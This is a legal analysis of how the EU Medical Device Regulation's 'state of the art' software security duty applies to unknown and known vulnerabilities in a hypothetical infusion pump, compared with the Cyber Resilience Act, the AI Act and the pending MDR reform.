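But the MDR's longer phrase, "generally acknowledged state of the art", fits the German scheme badly. The Constitutional Court distinguished generally accepted *rules* from the *state of the art*, whereas the MDR's phrase combines general acceptance with the state of the art. Drafters who had the Kalkar levels in mind would probably not have written that. It is also hard to see why they would want a stricter standard for a pump's software than for the control of risks from its motor. The faster pace of change in software security may be a reason,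 but it would be a justification made after the drafting.

The ISO guide also counts against this view because it treats the two phrases as synonyms, though it does not bind a court. The strongest legal objection is that the test comes from a German decision about a reactor, and courts in other member states have no duty to start from that decision. Since *CILFIT* (1982), the Court of Justice has held that a term in EU law does not necessarily mean what it means in national law. The German judges themselves described the middle level only for comparison, because the Atomic Energy Act used the highest one.

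Evidence from Austria suggests that the state of the art is distinct from accepted practice there too. Judmann, an honorary professor at the Vienna University of Technology, told a construction conference in 2021 that the state of the art may be widespread but need not be. He added that the relevant specialists must know of it, and he assumed that it is economically feasible. One engineer's slides do not establish Austrian law, but they show that the German distinction makes sense to practitioners outside Germany.

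### The most effective means at a reasonable cost

EU machinery law supports the same conclusion without depending on Kalkar. The 2006 Machinery Directive also belongs to the New Approach and leaves "state of the art" undefined, but the European Commission explains the phrase in its guide to the directive, most recently in April 2024. According to the guide, to match the state of the art, a manufacturer must use the "most effective technical means that are available at the time" at a reasonable cost. The reasonable cost depends on the total cost of that category of machinery and how serious the possible harm is.

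Cost matters a good deal when the risk is a minor injury from which people fully recover. When an existing solution would reduce the risk of death, the Commission says the cost barrier is "extremely high", so a manufacturer could rarely reject the solution as too expensive. Manufacturers do not have to use solutions that are still at the research stage or not generally available on the market.

This account addresses the question of cost that section 17.2 leaves open. Schmitz treats cost as a separate reason for doing less than the state of the art, while the Commission includes it in the definition. The results will often be similar. Under either approach, a manufacturer need not adopt an expensive defence against a trivial risk, but the maker of a pump that could kill a patient would struggle to use cost to justify omitting a defence.

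A manufacturer that builds a series of machines to one design must also upgrade the design during production when better means become available, after a reasonable time to redesign it. Section 17.2 covers manufacture as well as development, so pumps made in 2026 may have to meet a higher standard than the one that applied when their design was finished in 2020.

According to the European Commission, harmonised standards show the state of the art when they are adopted and may become outdated. A manufacturer that chooses another solution must achieve at least the same level of safety. KAN goes further and argues that standards committees must not settle on the lowest common denominator when members disagree, though this is a claim about what committees should do rather than a description of what they do.

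The comparison is limited because the guide does not bind courts and explains a different clause. The Machinery Directive sets safety objectives but accepts that the state of the art may make it impossible to meet them fully, so the phrase softens a strict duty. Section 17.2 instead makes following the state of the art the duty itself. The two laws still overlap, because under the MDR a device that is also machinery must meet the machinery requirements where they are more specific than Annex I. It would be strange if a pump had to follow one idea of the state of the art for its moving parts and an unrelated one for its code.

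### Defences that also stop unknown attacks

On this view, the manufacturer must choose its protective measures from the best available, but the duty does not require anyone to discover new threats. It covers an unknown threat only where a measure that is already required would happen to stop that threat.

Cryptography provides a real example. On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

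Suppose the pump's signatures used one of the affected methods, which the companies did not name. A manufacturer that had switched to the NIST standards because it feared quantum computers would have protected its patients against a weakness it had never heard of. A manufacturer that kept building pumps with the old signatures would have complied with section 17.2 until the new ones became state of the art and breached it from then on, regardless of whether the hidden weakness existed or how dangerous it was.

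A corrected version of the pump's communications software is available for the published flaw, so this view requires the manufacturer to install it, as does Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's reading.

The two readings can lead to different results for the buffer overflow. On the industry-knowledge reading, a manufacturer that tested its code competently and missed the flaw has complied. But programming languages such as Rust and Ada, which have been available for years, check by default that data fits into the memory reserved for it, so most overflows end in a refused operation or a controlled stop. If using such a language for the file-reading code was feasible at reasonable cost, a manufacturer that chose an unprotected one may have breached section 17.2 despite its careful tests, even if most of its competitors made the same choice. The manufacturer could reply that its older language, combined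 with other safeguards, was equally effective. The explanation of the German IT Security Act quoted by the BSI allows for such equivalence.

The manufacturer's duty to defend against the radio attack depends on whether a defence is available outside the laboratory. If only the universities that demonstrated the attack have a working countermeasure, the manufacturer need not use it. But if carmakers can already buy software that compares a sensor's reading with other measurements and rejects an implausible one, the pump manufacturer may have to adopt something similar, such as checking the reported flow against the speed of the motor. It would be no defence that no pump manufacturer does so. Shielding the sensor would be a hardware change, so any duty to do it would have to come from another part of Annex I.

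Nobody could have designed a defence against the attack through the memory chips. The pump might still withstand it if its software regularly checks the stored dose limits against a protected reference value, a technique engineers use against ordinary data corruption. On this view, the duty can require the check because it is effective and available, even if it is not yet customary in pumps. If the attack defeats that check and every other measure on the market, the manufacturer has complied with section 17.2 even though the patient is injured ten years later.

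## The view that risk management duties reach threats nobody has yet identified

A pump that satisfies Section 17.2 can still fail other requirements in Annex I. Several of these do not mention the state of the art, and some do not refer to anyone's knowledge at all. A third view of the manufacturer's duty is based on these requirements. On this view, whether the industry had heard of an attack matters less than whether the manufacturer looked for weaknesses, limited the harm that any weakness could do, and responded when a new one was discovered.

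This view is compatible with either of the other two. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, for instance, apply their limit only to section 17.2. But the view also affects section 17.2, which requires manufacturers to take account of the principles of risk management. If those principles include a search for undiscovered flaws, the duty to follow the state of the art does too.

### What limits each duty

In Annex I, the European Parliament and Council limited some sections to known or foreseeable hazards, but in others they required as much protection as is feasible, whether or not anyone knows of the danger.

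| Section | What the manufacturer must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Apply this definition wherever Annex I says "as far as possible" | Feasibility: reducing a risk must not worsen the balance of benefits and risks |
| 3 | Run a risk management system throughout the device's life | Knowledge: known and foreseeable hazards, reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| 4 | Control risks until those that remain are acceptable | Feasibility, taking account of the generally acknowledged state of the art |
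| 8 | Minimise risks and keep them acceptable | Knowledge: known and foreseeable risks |
| 17.1 | Ensure reliable performance, and reduce the risks that follow a single fault | Neither for performance; feasibility for faults |
| 17.4 | Set out the minimum hardware, network and security conditions for running the software | Neither |
| 18.8 | Protect against unauthorised access that could stop the device working as intended | Feasibility |

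Sections 3 and 8 fit the industry-knowledge reading best, because neither covers a hazard that nobody could foresee. But section 3 also describes risk management as a continuous process. The manufacturer must evaluate what it learns from production and from devices in use, which can add hazards to the list after the sale, and must change its control measures if necessary.

Section 4 looks wider than section 3 because it requires the manufacturer to judge the overall remaining risk as well as the risk from each hazard. In practice a manufacturer can only judge hazards it has identified, so the limit in section 3 largely applies here too. Section 4 also requires the manufacturer to put safe design first, then protective measures such as alarms, then warnings and training. A manufacturer that could have removed a weakness by design therefore can't just ask nurses to watch for odd infusion rates.

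Section 18.8 is the best textual support for this view. The MDR counts software as an active device, so the section applies to stand-alone software as well as to pumps. It requires protection against unauthorised access by any method "as far as possible". A manufacturer that left a network connection open without a password could not defend itself by saying that no attacker had yet tried it.

Feasibility still limits this duty, because security measures can themselves harm patients. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Cybersecurity for medical devices* (2019) gives the example of an implanted heart device, which needs strong access controls in normal conditions but must be accessible to medical staff without restrictions in an emergency. Under section 2, a manufacturer should not add an access control if the harm from delayed treatment would outweigh the harm from the attacks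 it prevents.

Section 17.1 does not depend on the cause of a failure. A corrupted dose limit is equally dangerous whether an attacker or a failing component corrupted it. However, a court might not treat an attack as a "single fault condition", because an attacker may disable several safeguards at once.

Section 17.4 imposes a weaker duty than its lack of limits suggests. The MDCG reads it as requiring manufacturers to tell hospitals what protection their networks and security measures must provide when the manufacturer could not build that protection into the device. However, in the MDCG's view, a hospital's security measures should not generally compensate for vulnerabilities in the device unless the manufacturer has sufficient justification.

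Infusion pumps also fall under section 21.2, which covers devices that supply patients with energy or substances. The manufacturer must fit a means of preventing or indicating "any inadequacies" in the amount delivered that could pose a danger. This duty applies whatever made the amount wrong, whereas a later sentence in the section covers only accidental releases.

### The official guidance on undiscovered vulnerabilities

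In section 2.4 of its guidance, the MDCG observes that most products contain vulnerabilities because software is complex. Whether anyone will discover and exploit a particular one "is unknown until it occurs". The MDCG therefore says manufacturers should assume that somebody might eventually find and use any vulnerability deemed exploitable, and should regard it as "an enabler for reasonably foreseeable misuse".

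The last phrase connects the guidance to section 3 of Annex I, which requires manufacturers to estimate and control the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. If exploiting an undiscovered flaw is foreseeable misuse, this duty covers it. The pump's manufacturer has not found the buffer overflow in its file-reading code, but it knows that such code is prone to them. On this reading, it must include the risk in its analysis before the first sale.

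Section 2.4 can also be read more narrowly, because a vulnerability has to be identified before anyone can deem it exploitable. On that reading, the section only stops a manufacturer from ignoring a flaw it has found on the grounds that no attacker has used it yet. The remarks about flaws that exist in most products and may never come to light fit the wider reading better.

Section 3.3 of the guidance supports the narrow reading. The MDCG calls the list of "known vulnerabilities and attack vectors" the basis for specifying a device's security capabilities, such as user authentication and malware protection. A note in section 3.4 adds that most vulnerabilities are unknown, and that an attack through a known one may be considered foreseeable. A manufacturer could infer that an attack through an unknown vulnerability is not foreseeable.

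That inference goes beyond the text of the note. In the same section, the MDCG recommends threat modelling to identify vulnerabilities, so the list cannot be limited to vulnerabilities that others have already published.

Section 3.2 suggests a way to reconcile these passages. The MDCG allows a safety risk assessment to list generic hazards such as denial of service, execution of code and memory corruption, so the manufacturer does not have to describe every attack that leads to the same danger. "Memory corruption" covers both the buffer overflow and the attack through the memory chips, which nobody could describe on the day of sale. A manufacturer can thus know of a hazard without knowing everything that might cause it, and section 3 of Annex I refers to known and foreseeable *hazards*, not to known attacks.

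Section 1.4 of the guidance also bears on what counts as knowledge. Manufacturers should demonstrate the state of the art from applicable standards and guidance, "their own proprietary knowledge" and publicly available scientific and technical information. A manufacturer whose engineers have privately found a weakness would therefore struggle to rely on the industry's ignorance of it. Published research on radio attacks is also relevant, even if no standard mentions it. The passage does not require manufacturers to read every journal, though, and the MDCG adds that the response should be proportionate to the risk.

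The MDCG last revised the guidance in July 2020. *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* (Jung and Son, 2026) compared the latest versions of Korean, US and EU rules available on 7 March 2026, and still used the 2020 revision as the EU text. OpenRegulatory's explanatory page for manufacturers, *MDCG 2019-16* (2026), presented the same revision in August.

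A replacement for the guidance is under discussion. In early 2025, the Polish Presidency's *PL PRES Survey on Cybersecurity of Medical Devices* asked whether respondents could send an expert to a task force if the MDCG decided to form one. According to Team-NB, the leader of such a task force had drafted a report by February 2026 that called for revised guidance and standards. Team-NB agreed with that call. A new version could resolve the tension between sections 2.4 and 3.3 in favour of either section.

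### Ways to address flaws nobody has found

A duty to deal with undiscovered flaws is workable because manufacturers can search for them and can build the device so that a flaw they miss does less damage. IEC 81001-5-1 calls for both. The IEC describes the standard's requirements as "minimum best practices" for a secure software life cycle and derived them from a standard for industrial control systems.

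Manufacturers begin by identifying vulnerabilities, threats and their adverse effects. The standard requires this but leaves the methods of threat modelling to an annex of optional advice. One method, STRIDE, sorts threats into six types, including tampering and pretending to be someone else. The pump's designers would go through each connection and ask, for example, whether someone could alter the dose-limit file on its way from the hospital or send a false one. They can do this without any record of past attacks. *On Medical Device Cybersecurity Compliance in EU* (2021) places threat modelling among the first steps of secure development and derives the software's security requirements from the results.

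Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets through one meets another. The pump could check a digital signature before it opens a dose-limit file. It could run the file-reading code without permission to control the motor, and separate code could refuse any rate above a fixed maximum. An attacker who exploited the buffer overflow would then control the file-reading code but could not directly set a lethal rate. The designers can add all these layers without knowing that the overflow exists.

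Fuzz testing is the most direct search for flaws of this kind. An automated tool called a fuzzer would feed the pump thousands of malformed dose-limit files, with oversized fields or missing records, and check for crashes. *Misuse/Abuse Testing*, a page of advice from the security organisation OWASP, lists as an advantage that the method does not depend on preconceptions about how the system behaves. Fuzzing can therefore find faults that people and structured tests often miss. *CyMed* (2023), a framework for testing connected medical devices, recommends that manufacturers build their code so that the fuzzer can track which parts the tests have reached.

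Fuzzers typically look for flaws such as overflows in file-reading code, but no amount of fuzzing can prove that no flaw remains. *CyMed* also describes the search for unknown vulnerabilities as "not necessarily mandatory", though it urges manufacturers to try. This is evidence against treating every such test as a settled legal minimum. The MDCG is firmer about testing in general, calling it the primary means of verifying and validating security and listing fuzz testing, vulnerability scanning and penetration testing as possible methods.

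IEC 81001-5-1 treats testing defences against identified threats, testing for vulnerabilities, and penetration testing as separate activities. It also has a clause on conflicts of interest between testers and developers. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, says a manufacturer can have either a separate internal team or an outside company do the testing. Independence matters because developers tend to test for the mistakes they have already thought of.

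After release, the standard also requires the manufacturer to monitor public incident reports, analyse reported vulnerabilities and deliver security updates on time. The IEC clarified in its 2025 interpretation sheet that the manufacturer should identify and manage the security risks of all components from other companies, but that the clauses on delivering updates apply only to software the manufacturer maintains. If a vulnerability becomes known in a component that is no longer supported, the manufacturer can choose another way to keep the product secure.

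When manufacturers fix a security flaw, the Johner Institute advises them to also ask whether a fault in their own procedures let it through. For example, if an attacker got in through a network port left open by accident, the manufacturer should close the port and add port scans to its routine tests. Such tests can reveal other flaws of the same kind that nobody has reported.

### How a threat becomes known after the sale

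Under Articles 83 to 89 of the MDR, the manufacturer's duties continue while hospitals are using the pump. Articles 83 and 84 require a surveillance system and a plan for it. Articles 85 and 86 require reports on the results, and the device's risk class determines the type of report. Article 87 covers serious incidents and corrective actions, Article 88 covers trends in less serious incidents, and Article 89 covers the investigation of what went wrong.

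The MDCG expects the surveillance system to cover cybersecurity, including other companies' hardware and software. Its reason, given in section 3.8 of the guidance, is that a device secure against the vulnerabilities known today may become insecure, and possibly unsafe, when new vulnerabilities or methods of attack appear. RAPS's *Security Risk Management*, a chapter in a handbook for regulatory professionals, lists what to monitor, including newly discovered vulnerabilities, incidents in the field, the results of continued testing, and notices that a supplier is ending support for a component.

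Suppose a researcher publishes the pump's buffer overflow two years after the first sale. The overflow is then a known hazard, and section 3 of Annex I requires the manufacturer to reassess the risk. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the manufacturer must change its control measures, probably by issuing a software update. An update to prevent deaths or serious injuries is likely to be a "field safety corrective action", which the manufacturer must report to the authorities even if no patient has been harmed. According to the MDCG, how fast hospitals should receive the update depends on the risk.

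A manufacturer that did nothing would breach these duties even if the pump had met the state of the art when it was sold. Its liability to an injured patient for a missing update is a separate matter.

The reporting rules cover fewer threats than the duty to monitor does. Jung and Son found that the EU's reporting system for devices covers a cybersecurity event only when it amounts to a serious incident. Companies often handle vulnerabilities and near misses through separate information security processes. The definition of a serious incident is fairly wide, since it includes events that *might* have led to death or serious harm. One of the MDCG's examples is an insulin pump that a patient could reconfigure by remote control. But an incident is normally a malfunction or deterioration, and a flaw a laboratory finds in a normally working pump may be neither. The manufacturer would still have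 to assess the flaw, but the authorities might not hear of it unless a corrective action followed.

Surveillance also depends on somebody revealing the threat. If criminals find the overflow first and keep it secret, the manufacturer has nothing to collect until they use it, and the first evidence may be an injured patient. This is a good reason not to treat the duties after sale as a substitute for defence in depth.

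### How far these duties can go

The MDCG's cybersecurity guidance, like its other guidance, is not binding. This is a serious difficulty for section 2.4, because a manufacturer could argue in court that the MDCG had stretched the word "foreseeable". Outside court, the guidance still has considerable force. *From Principles to Practice*, a study listed by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes it as the most widely accepted EU framework for the cybersecurity of connected devices. Jung and Son go further, saying that manufacturers in practice have to comply with the relevant guidance to market a device. Jung has prepared device submissions in the EU, so this is partly a practitioner's judgement.

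Without the guidance, only Annex I would support the view. Sections 17.1, 18.8 and 21.2 would still cover many attacks that change a dose, but a general duty to search for undiscovered flaws would have less support.

"Foreseeable" also still limits the duty to what a manufacturer could know, even when read generously. Much depends on how the threat is described. An attack through one particular overflow is unforeseeable, even though anyone could foresee that attackers would find some flaw in code that reads files from a network. If the description is too broad, everything becomes foreseeable, since a manufacturer can always foresee that something will go wrong. A sensible limit is the point where the description no longer helps an engineer choose a countermeasure. "An undiscovered property of matter" is too broad by this test, but "corrupted dose limits" is specific enough because engineers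 know how to check stored data.

Pohjosaho, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *A modular risk management framework for integrating cybersecurity and patient safety*, object on more technical grounds that ISO 14971 implicitly assumes dangers have non-malicious causes and manufacturers can estimate their probability. But attackers adapt to defences, and past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. "Reduce as far as possible" therefore means little when applied to every weakness an attacker might exploit.

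Pohjosaho and colleagues propose that manufacturers assess security threats separately, by how easy an attack would be and whether anyone would notice it in time. If a threat could harm a patient, it also enters the safety assessment, where the duty to reduce risk as far as possible applies. The separation seems useful, and it doesn't require manufacturers to invent a probability when no records exist. Pohjosaho and colleagues have applied it in real projects, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured whether it produces better results. It conflicts slightly with section 18.8, which applies "as far as possible" directly to unauthorised access. The conflict is small because the section covers only access that could stop the device from working as intended.

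Testing could go on forever, since a fuzzer can run for years and each day without a crash proves very little. The MDR does not require endless testing, because section 4 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable and section 2 rules out measures that would make the device worse overall. Extra protection can make a device worse. Pohjosaho and colleagues describe a pump that rejects unsigned changes to its settings and returns to the last valid ones. An attacker could repeatedly send false updates until the pump locked up and interrupted treatment.

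Neither section specifies whether a manufacturer needs two weeks of fuzzing or ten. That depends on either professional practice or the best methods available, so the disagreement between the industry-knowledge reading and the stricter German one also applies here. A manufacturer may have to guard against threats that nobody has identified, but only with existing methods.

### The four threats to the pump

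The MDCG regards an attack through the published flaw as foreseeable, particularly if neither the hospital's environment nor another control prevents it. Sections 3, 4 and 8 of Annex I then require the manufacturer to control the risk, normally by installing the corrected version. Because risk management continues throughout the device's life, this duty also covers pumps the manufacturer sold before the flaw became public.

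In the buffer overflow example, competent testing is enough under the industry-knowledge reading, even if it misses the flaw. Under this view, the manufacturer must also have limited what an attacker could do with a flaw that the tests missed. If one overflow gave an attacker full control of the motor, and the pump had no independent check on the rate, a regulator could argue that the pump did not meet sections 18.8 and 21.2. If the attacker had to combine several undiscovered flaws to defeat several sensible layers of protection, the manufacturer would probably have complied.

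Other sections of Annex I address the radio attack more directly than section 17.2 does. Section 14.2 requires manufacturers to reduce, as far as possible, the risks from "reasonably foreseeable external influences", and its examples include electromagnetic effects and radio interference. Section 18.6 requires enough immunity to electromagnetic interference for the device to work as intended. The legislators probably had accidental interference in mind, such as a telephone near the pump, but the wording does not exclude a deliberate signal. Once laboratories have published the attack on similar sensors, a manufacturer would find it hard to call the attack unforeseeable. Both sections apply to hardware, so they could require the manufacturer to shield the sensor. Section 18.8 is less useful, because someone who sends a false signal to a sensor from across the room may not have gained "access"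 to anything.

Before the sale, the manufacturer could have identified corrupted dose limits as a hazard, even though nobody could have identified the attack through the memory chips. Leaving out a feasible check of the stored limits may therefore breach sections 3, 4 and 17.2 of Annex I. If no available measure would have worked, the pump complied when the manufacturer sold it.

When the physicists publish their discovery ten years later, the manufacturer must reassess the risk and, if it is unacceptable, correct the pumps or advise hospitals to stop using them. It is unclear how long this duty lasts, because Section 3 of Annex I covers the "entire lifecycle" of a device, while the MDCG describes security monitoring during its "support lifetime". If a hospital keeps using the pump after the manufacturer has ended support, the two could disagree about whether anyone still has to fix it.

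## How other EU rules and the pending device reform separate known from unknown flaws

Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's limit on section 17.2 would be easier to defend if EU legislators normally excused manufacturers from dealing with threats they don't know about. The 2024 Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that contain software or connect to a network, and the AI Act, from the same year, sets requirements for AI systems, including those in some medical devices. Both use the word "known", which does not appear in section 17.2.

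### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act exempts devices that the MDR covers, so it does not apply to the infusion pump. It would apply to a wireless garden-watering pump if the same factory made one with the same communications software and file-reading code. From 11 December 2027, Annex I of the Act, as adopted in 2024, would require the manufacturer to sell the garden pump without "known exploitable vulnerabilities".

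The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an attacker could use effectively in practical conditions. It does not define "known", so it is unclear whether the manufacturer itself must know of the flaw or publication somewhere is enough. The published flaw in the communications software is known under almost any definition, so the manufacturer must install the corrected version before selling the garden pump, unless attackers could not use the flaw in practice. The undiscovered buffer overflow does not breach this requirement.

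The annex that bans known flaws also requires manufacturers to protect products against unauthorised access, limit the points at which an attacker could get in, and reduce the harm from an incident. Manufacturers must also test their products' security regularly. These duties depend on the manufacturer's risk assessment, but they do not mention known vulnerabilities. If the file-reading code could control the motor without any safeguard, the garden pump might breach the Act even though nobody had found the overflow.

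In the recitals, the legislators justified exempting medical devices by noting that the MDR already addresses cybersecurity risks, requires risk management and has had its own security guidance since 2019. They evidently thought that patients had comparable protection under device law. If the MDR excused manufacturers for every threat unknown to the device industry, an infusion pump could have weaker legal protection than a garden pump, and the exemption would make little sense.

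This is a good argument against a general knowledge limit in device law. It is weaker when applied to section 17.2 alone, because the MDR's rules on unauthorised access and risk management could provide the comparable protection.

### The AI Act

Suppose the manufacturer adds a machine learning model that sets the infusion rate from the patient's pulse and breathing. The AI Act treats such a model as high-risk if it is a safety component of a device that a notified body must assess.

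Under Article 9, the manufacturer must identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of a high-risk system. It must also evaluate other risks revealed by data collected after the sale. This closely resembles the MDR's duty to manage known and foreseeable hazards.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities, whether or not those vulnerabilities are known. It lists several attacks that manufacturers must address where appropriate, including tampering with training data and feeding a model inputs designed to cause mistakes.

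Researchers were describing such misleading inputs by 2013. A manufacturer must address them whether or not others in its industry already do. The radio attack on the pump is similar, because a false flow reading could mislead a model that relies on the sensor. Article 15 therefore shows that EU legislators are willing to require protection against attacks known mainly from research.

Article 8 makes this duty less strict than it looks, because manufacturers apply all the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A court would be unlikely to find that this requires a defence against an attack nobody has conceived. The Cyber Resilience Act supports this reading, because a high-risk AI product can generally satisfy Article 15's security duty by meeting that Act's requirements. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity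 must show that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires.

The AI Act uses "state of the art" both with and without the qualifier "generally acknowledged". Article 55 omits it, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". Article 50, on marking AI-generated content, includes the qualifier and adds that technical standards may reflect the state of the art.

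This pattern fits the German view that general acceptance is a lower level than the state of the art, but it is only a hint. The legislators did not explain the difference, and their wording in 2024 is poor evidence of what their predecessors meant in 2017.

| Provision | Key wording | What the wording governs |
|---|---|---|
| MDR, Annex I, section 17.2 | "in accordance with the state of the art" | How manufacturers develop and manufacture software |
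| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | without "known exploitable vulnerabilities" | The condition of the product at sale |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | No knowledge limit | Access control, exposure to attack and the harm from incidents |
| AI Act, Article 8 | "generally acknowledged state of the art" | How manufacturers apply all the high-risk requirements |
| AI Act, Article 9 | "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" | What the risk analysis must cover |
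| AI Act, Article 15 | No knowledge limit | Resilience against attacks |

### What the missing word implies

A lawyer arguing for a wide duty would say that EU legislators write "known" or "foreseeable" when they want to limit a duty to what is known or can be foreseen. They did so in both 2024 laws and in other sections of the MDR's Annex I. They left those words out of section 17.2, so a court should not add them. The comparison within the MDR is the strongest part of this argument, because the same legislators adopted all its sections at the same time.

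Defenders of Ludvigsen and Nagaraja can draw the opposite conclusion from the same texts. If legislators repeatedly limit security duties to what people know or can foresee, such a limit may be the normal assumption in EU product law. The 2024 Product Liability Directive also has a defence for undiscoverable defects. On this argument, "state of the art" already expresses the limit, so adding "known" to section 17.2 would have been redundant.

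Neither argument accounts for what each duty governs. The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities applies to the finished product. Without the word "known", it would outlaw almost any product with a hidden flaw, and most software has hidden flaws. Section 17.2 governs the manufacturer's methods, so it is workable without that word.

The missing word therefore does not make the manufacturer responsible for every hidden flaw, but the manufacturer must still use available methods to find such flaws or limit their effects.

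The two 2024 laws thus support part of Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's view. They give no reason to think that section 17.2 requires protection against the attack through the memory chips as such. But "reasonably foreseeable" is an objective test, so the laws offer little support for excluding an attack that researchers have published merely because pump manufacturers don't expect it.

### What the Commission would change in Annex I

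In December 2025 the European Commission proposed COM(2025) 1023, a broad revision of the MDR intended mainly to simplify the rules and reduce costs. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) states that Annex I will mention cybersecurity explicitly.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would add the word "cybersecurity" to the list in section 17.4, where manufacturers set out the minimum conditions for running their software. That list already includes IT security measures and protection against unauthorised access, so the addition may change very little. The Commission proposes no change to section 17.2 and no definition of the state of the art.

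The law firm Osborne Clarke expects the proposal to require manufacturers to show that they have applied state-of-the-art cybersecurity engineering, suited to the device's use, its environment and the possible consequences of an incident for patients. The amended section 17.4 does not contain such a duty, although much of that duty already follows from section 17.2.

The proposed wording slightly supports the view that section 17.2 has no separate exclusion for unknown threats. The Commission borrowed terms from the Cyber Resilience Act for a new reporting duty, but did not use that Act's wording to limit the MDR's security duties to known exploitable vulnerabilities. However, it may have left section 17.2 alone because it saw no problem there, and a proposal from 2025 does not conclusively show what the legislators meant in 2017.

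One new clause slightly supports the other side. Member states could set up a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised test with some rules relaxed, for a device with a significant clinical benefit over "similar existing alternatives or the state of the art". Here, "state of the art" describes an established level to which something new is compared. However, the clause concerns clinical benefit, not software security.

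The proposed changes to outside checks could matter more than the new word in section 17.4. The European Commission proposes to put some software in lower risk classes. For class IIa and many class IIb devices, notified bodies would examine the technical documentation of one representative device from a group or category, and would no longer routinely examine further samples after certification.

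Under the pending reform, certificates, which now last at most five years, would generally have no expiry date. Notified bodies would instead carry out periodic reviews in proportion to the risk. Renewal is an obvious time to check whether a pump designed years ago still meets the state of the art. Without it, more would depend on how thorough the periodic reviews were, and a manufacturer that fell behind the unchanged legal standard might go unnoticed for longer.

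### Reporting flaws that attackers have used

The Commission also wants to close a gap created by medical devices' exemption from the Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, that Act has required the maker of the garden pump to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in the pump. The maker of the infusion pump has no equivalent duty unless the event is also a serious incident under the MDR. In its proposal, the Commission calls the lack of reports on other security incidents "an important cybersecurity gap".

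A new Article 87a would require device manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The reports would go through Eudamed, the EU's device database, to national incident response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Manufacturers would have to report within 30 days of becoming aware of the problem.

That is a long time if attackers could use the same flaw against pumps in other hospitals. The Commission would also extend the general deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 to 30 days, though not for deaths, serious deterioration in health or public health threats.

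If attackers were the first to find the buffer overflow, Article 87a would require the manufacturer to report it once it learned of the attack, but the proposal would not make the manufacturer liable for having failed to discover the flaw earlier. The article would not apply if a researcher found the flaw and nobody exploited it. This reporting duty fits the risk management view well, but it does little to clarify what section 17.2 requires before the sale.

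### Which AI rules will apply to devices

The Commission's proposal would also remove most of the AI Act's direct effect on medical devices. Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. High-risk AI in products under Section A must meet the Act's full requirements, while only a few of its provisions apply to products under Section B. The Commission proposed moving the MDR from Section A to Section B to avoid overlapping duties. It could then write AI requirements for devices itself, taking those in the AI Act into account.

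The Parliament backed the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, according to the trade publication Medical Device Network. But on 7 May the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed to keep the MDR in Section A, the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports. They did so while negotiating a separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley.

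The omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU product law. The later date applies to the pump's model. It should also apply to high-risk diagnostic software sold without hardware, because the MDR treats that software as a device.

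Some overlap may still disappear. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a mechanism for limiting particular AI Act requirements that overlap with sectoral rules, such as those on medical devices. Until such limits apply, the pump's manufacturer will have to satisfy both laws from August 2028. Analysing the model's foreseeable risks under Article 9 would not excuse the manufacturer from developing the software according to the state of the art under section 17.2.

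### Progress in the Parliament and the Council

The revision of the MDR is not yet law. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 8 December 2026, according to *Medizinprodukte*, a press release from TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations. The association welcomed some changes but warned of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and weaker AI safety requirements. Its members earn money from testing, so they have an interest in keeping the checks. Still, the warning suggests that the dispute over AI in devices did not end with the omnibus.

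The Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The timing of the full Parliament's vote is less clear. The Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), says the Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) announced a vote in December, but may have meant the committee's. After the full Parliament votes, it must agree on a common text with the Council.

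That text could address known and unknown flaws more directly than the Commission's proposal does. In its June report, the Council of the European Union noted that governments still had to discuss how far the MDR should reflect the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements. The German Medical Association (2026) wants legislators to drop the move to Section B or write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the MDR.

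Either set of requirements would bring more rules into device law that expressly depend on what is known. If legislators banned known exploitable vulnerabilities in one section of Annex I and left section 17.2 unchanged, the contrast between the two sections would be much stronger than a contrast between separate laws. A manufacturer would then find it harder to argue that section 17.2 covers only known flaws, because another provision would already cover them.

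## Product liability and the defence that a defect could not have been discovered

A manufacturer that complies with section 17.2 can still face a claim for compensation if an attacker injures a patient through the infusion pump. Under product liability law, the pump must be as safe as people were entitled to expect, however carefully the manufacturer worked. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja think that this law's test of an industry's knowledge will overlap in practice with the state of the art standard. The two tests lead to the same result for an attack nobody has conceived, but they can lead to different results for the buffer overflow and the radio attack.

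### Liability without fault

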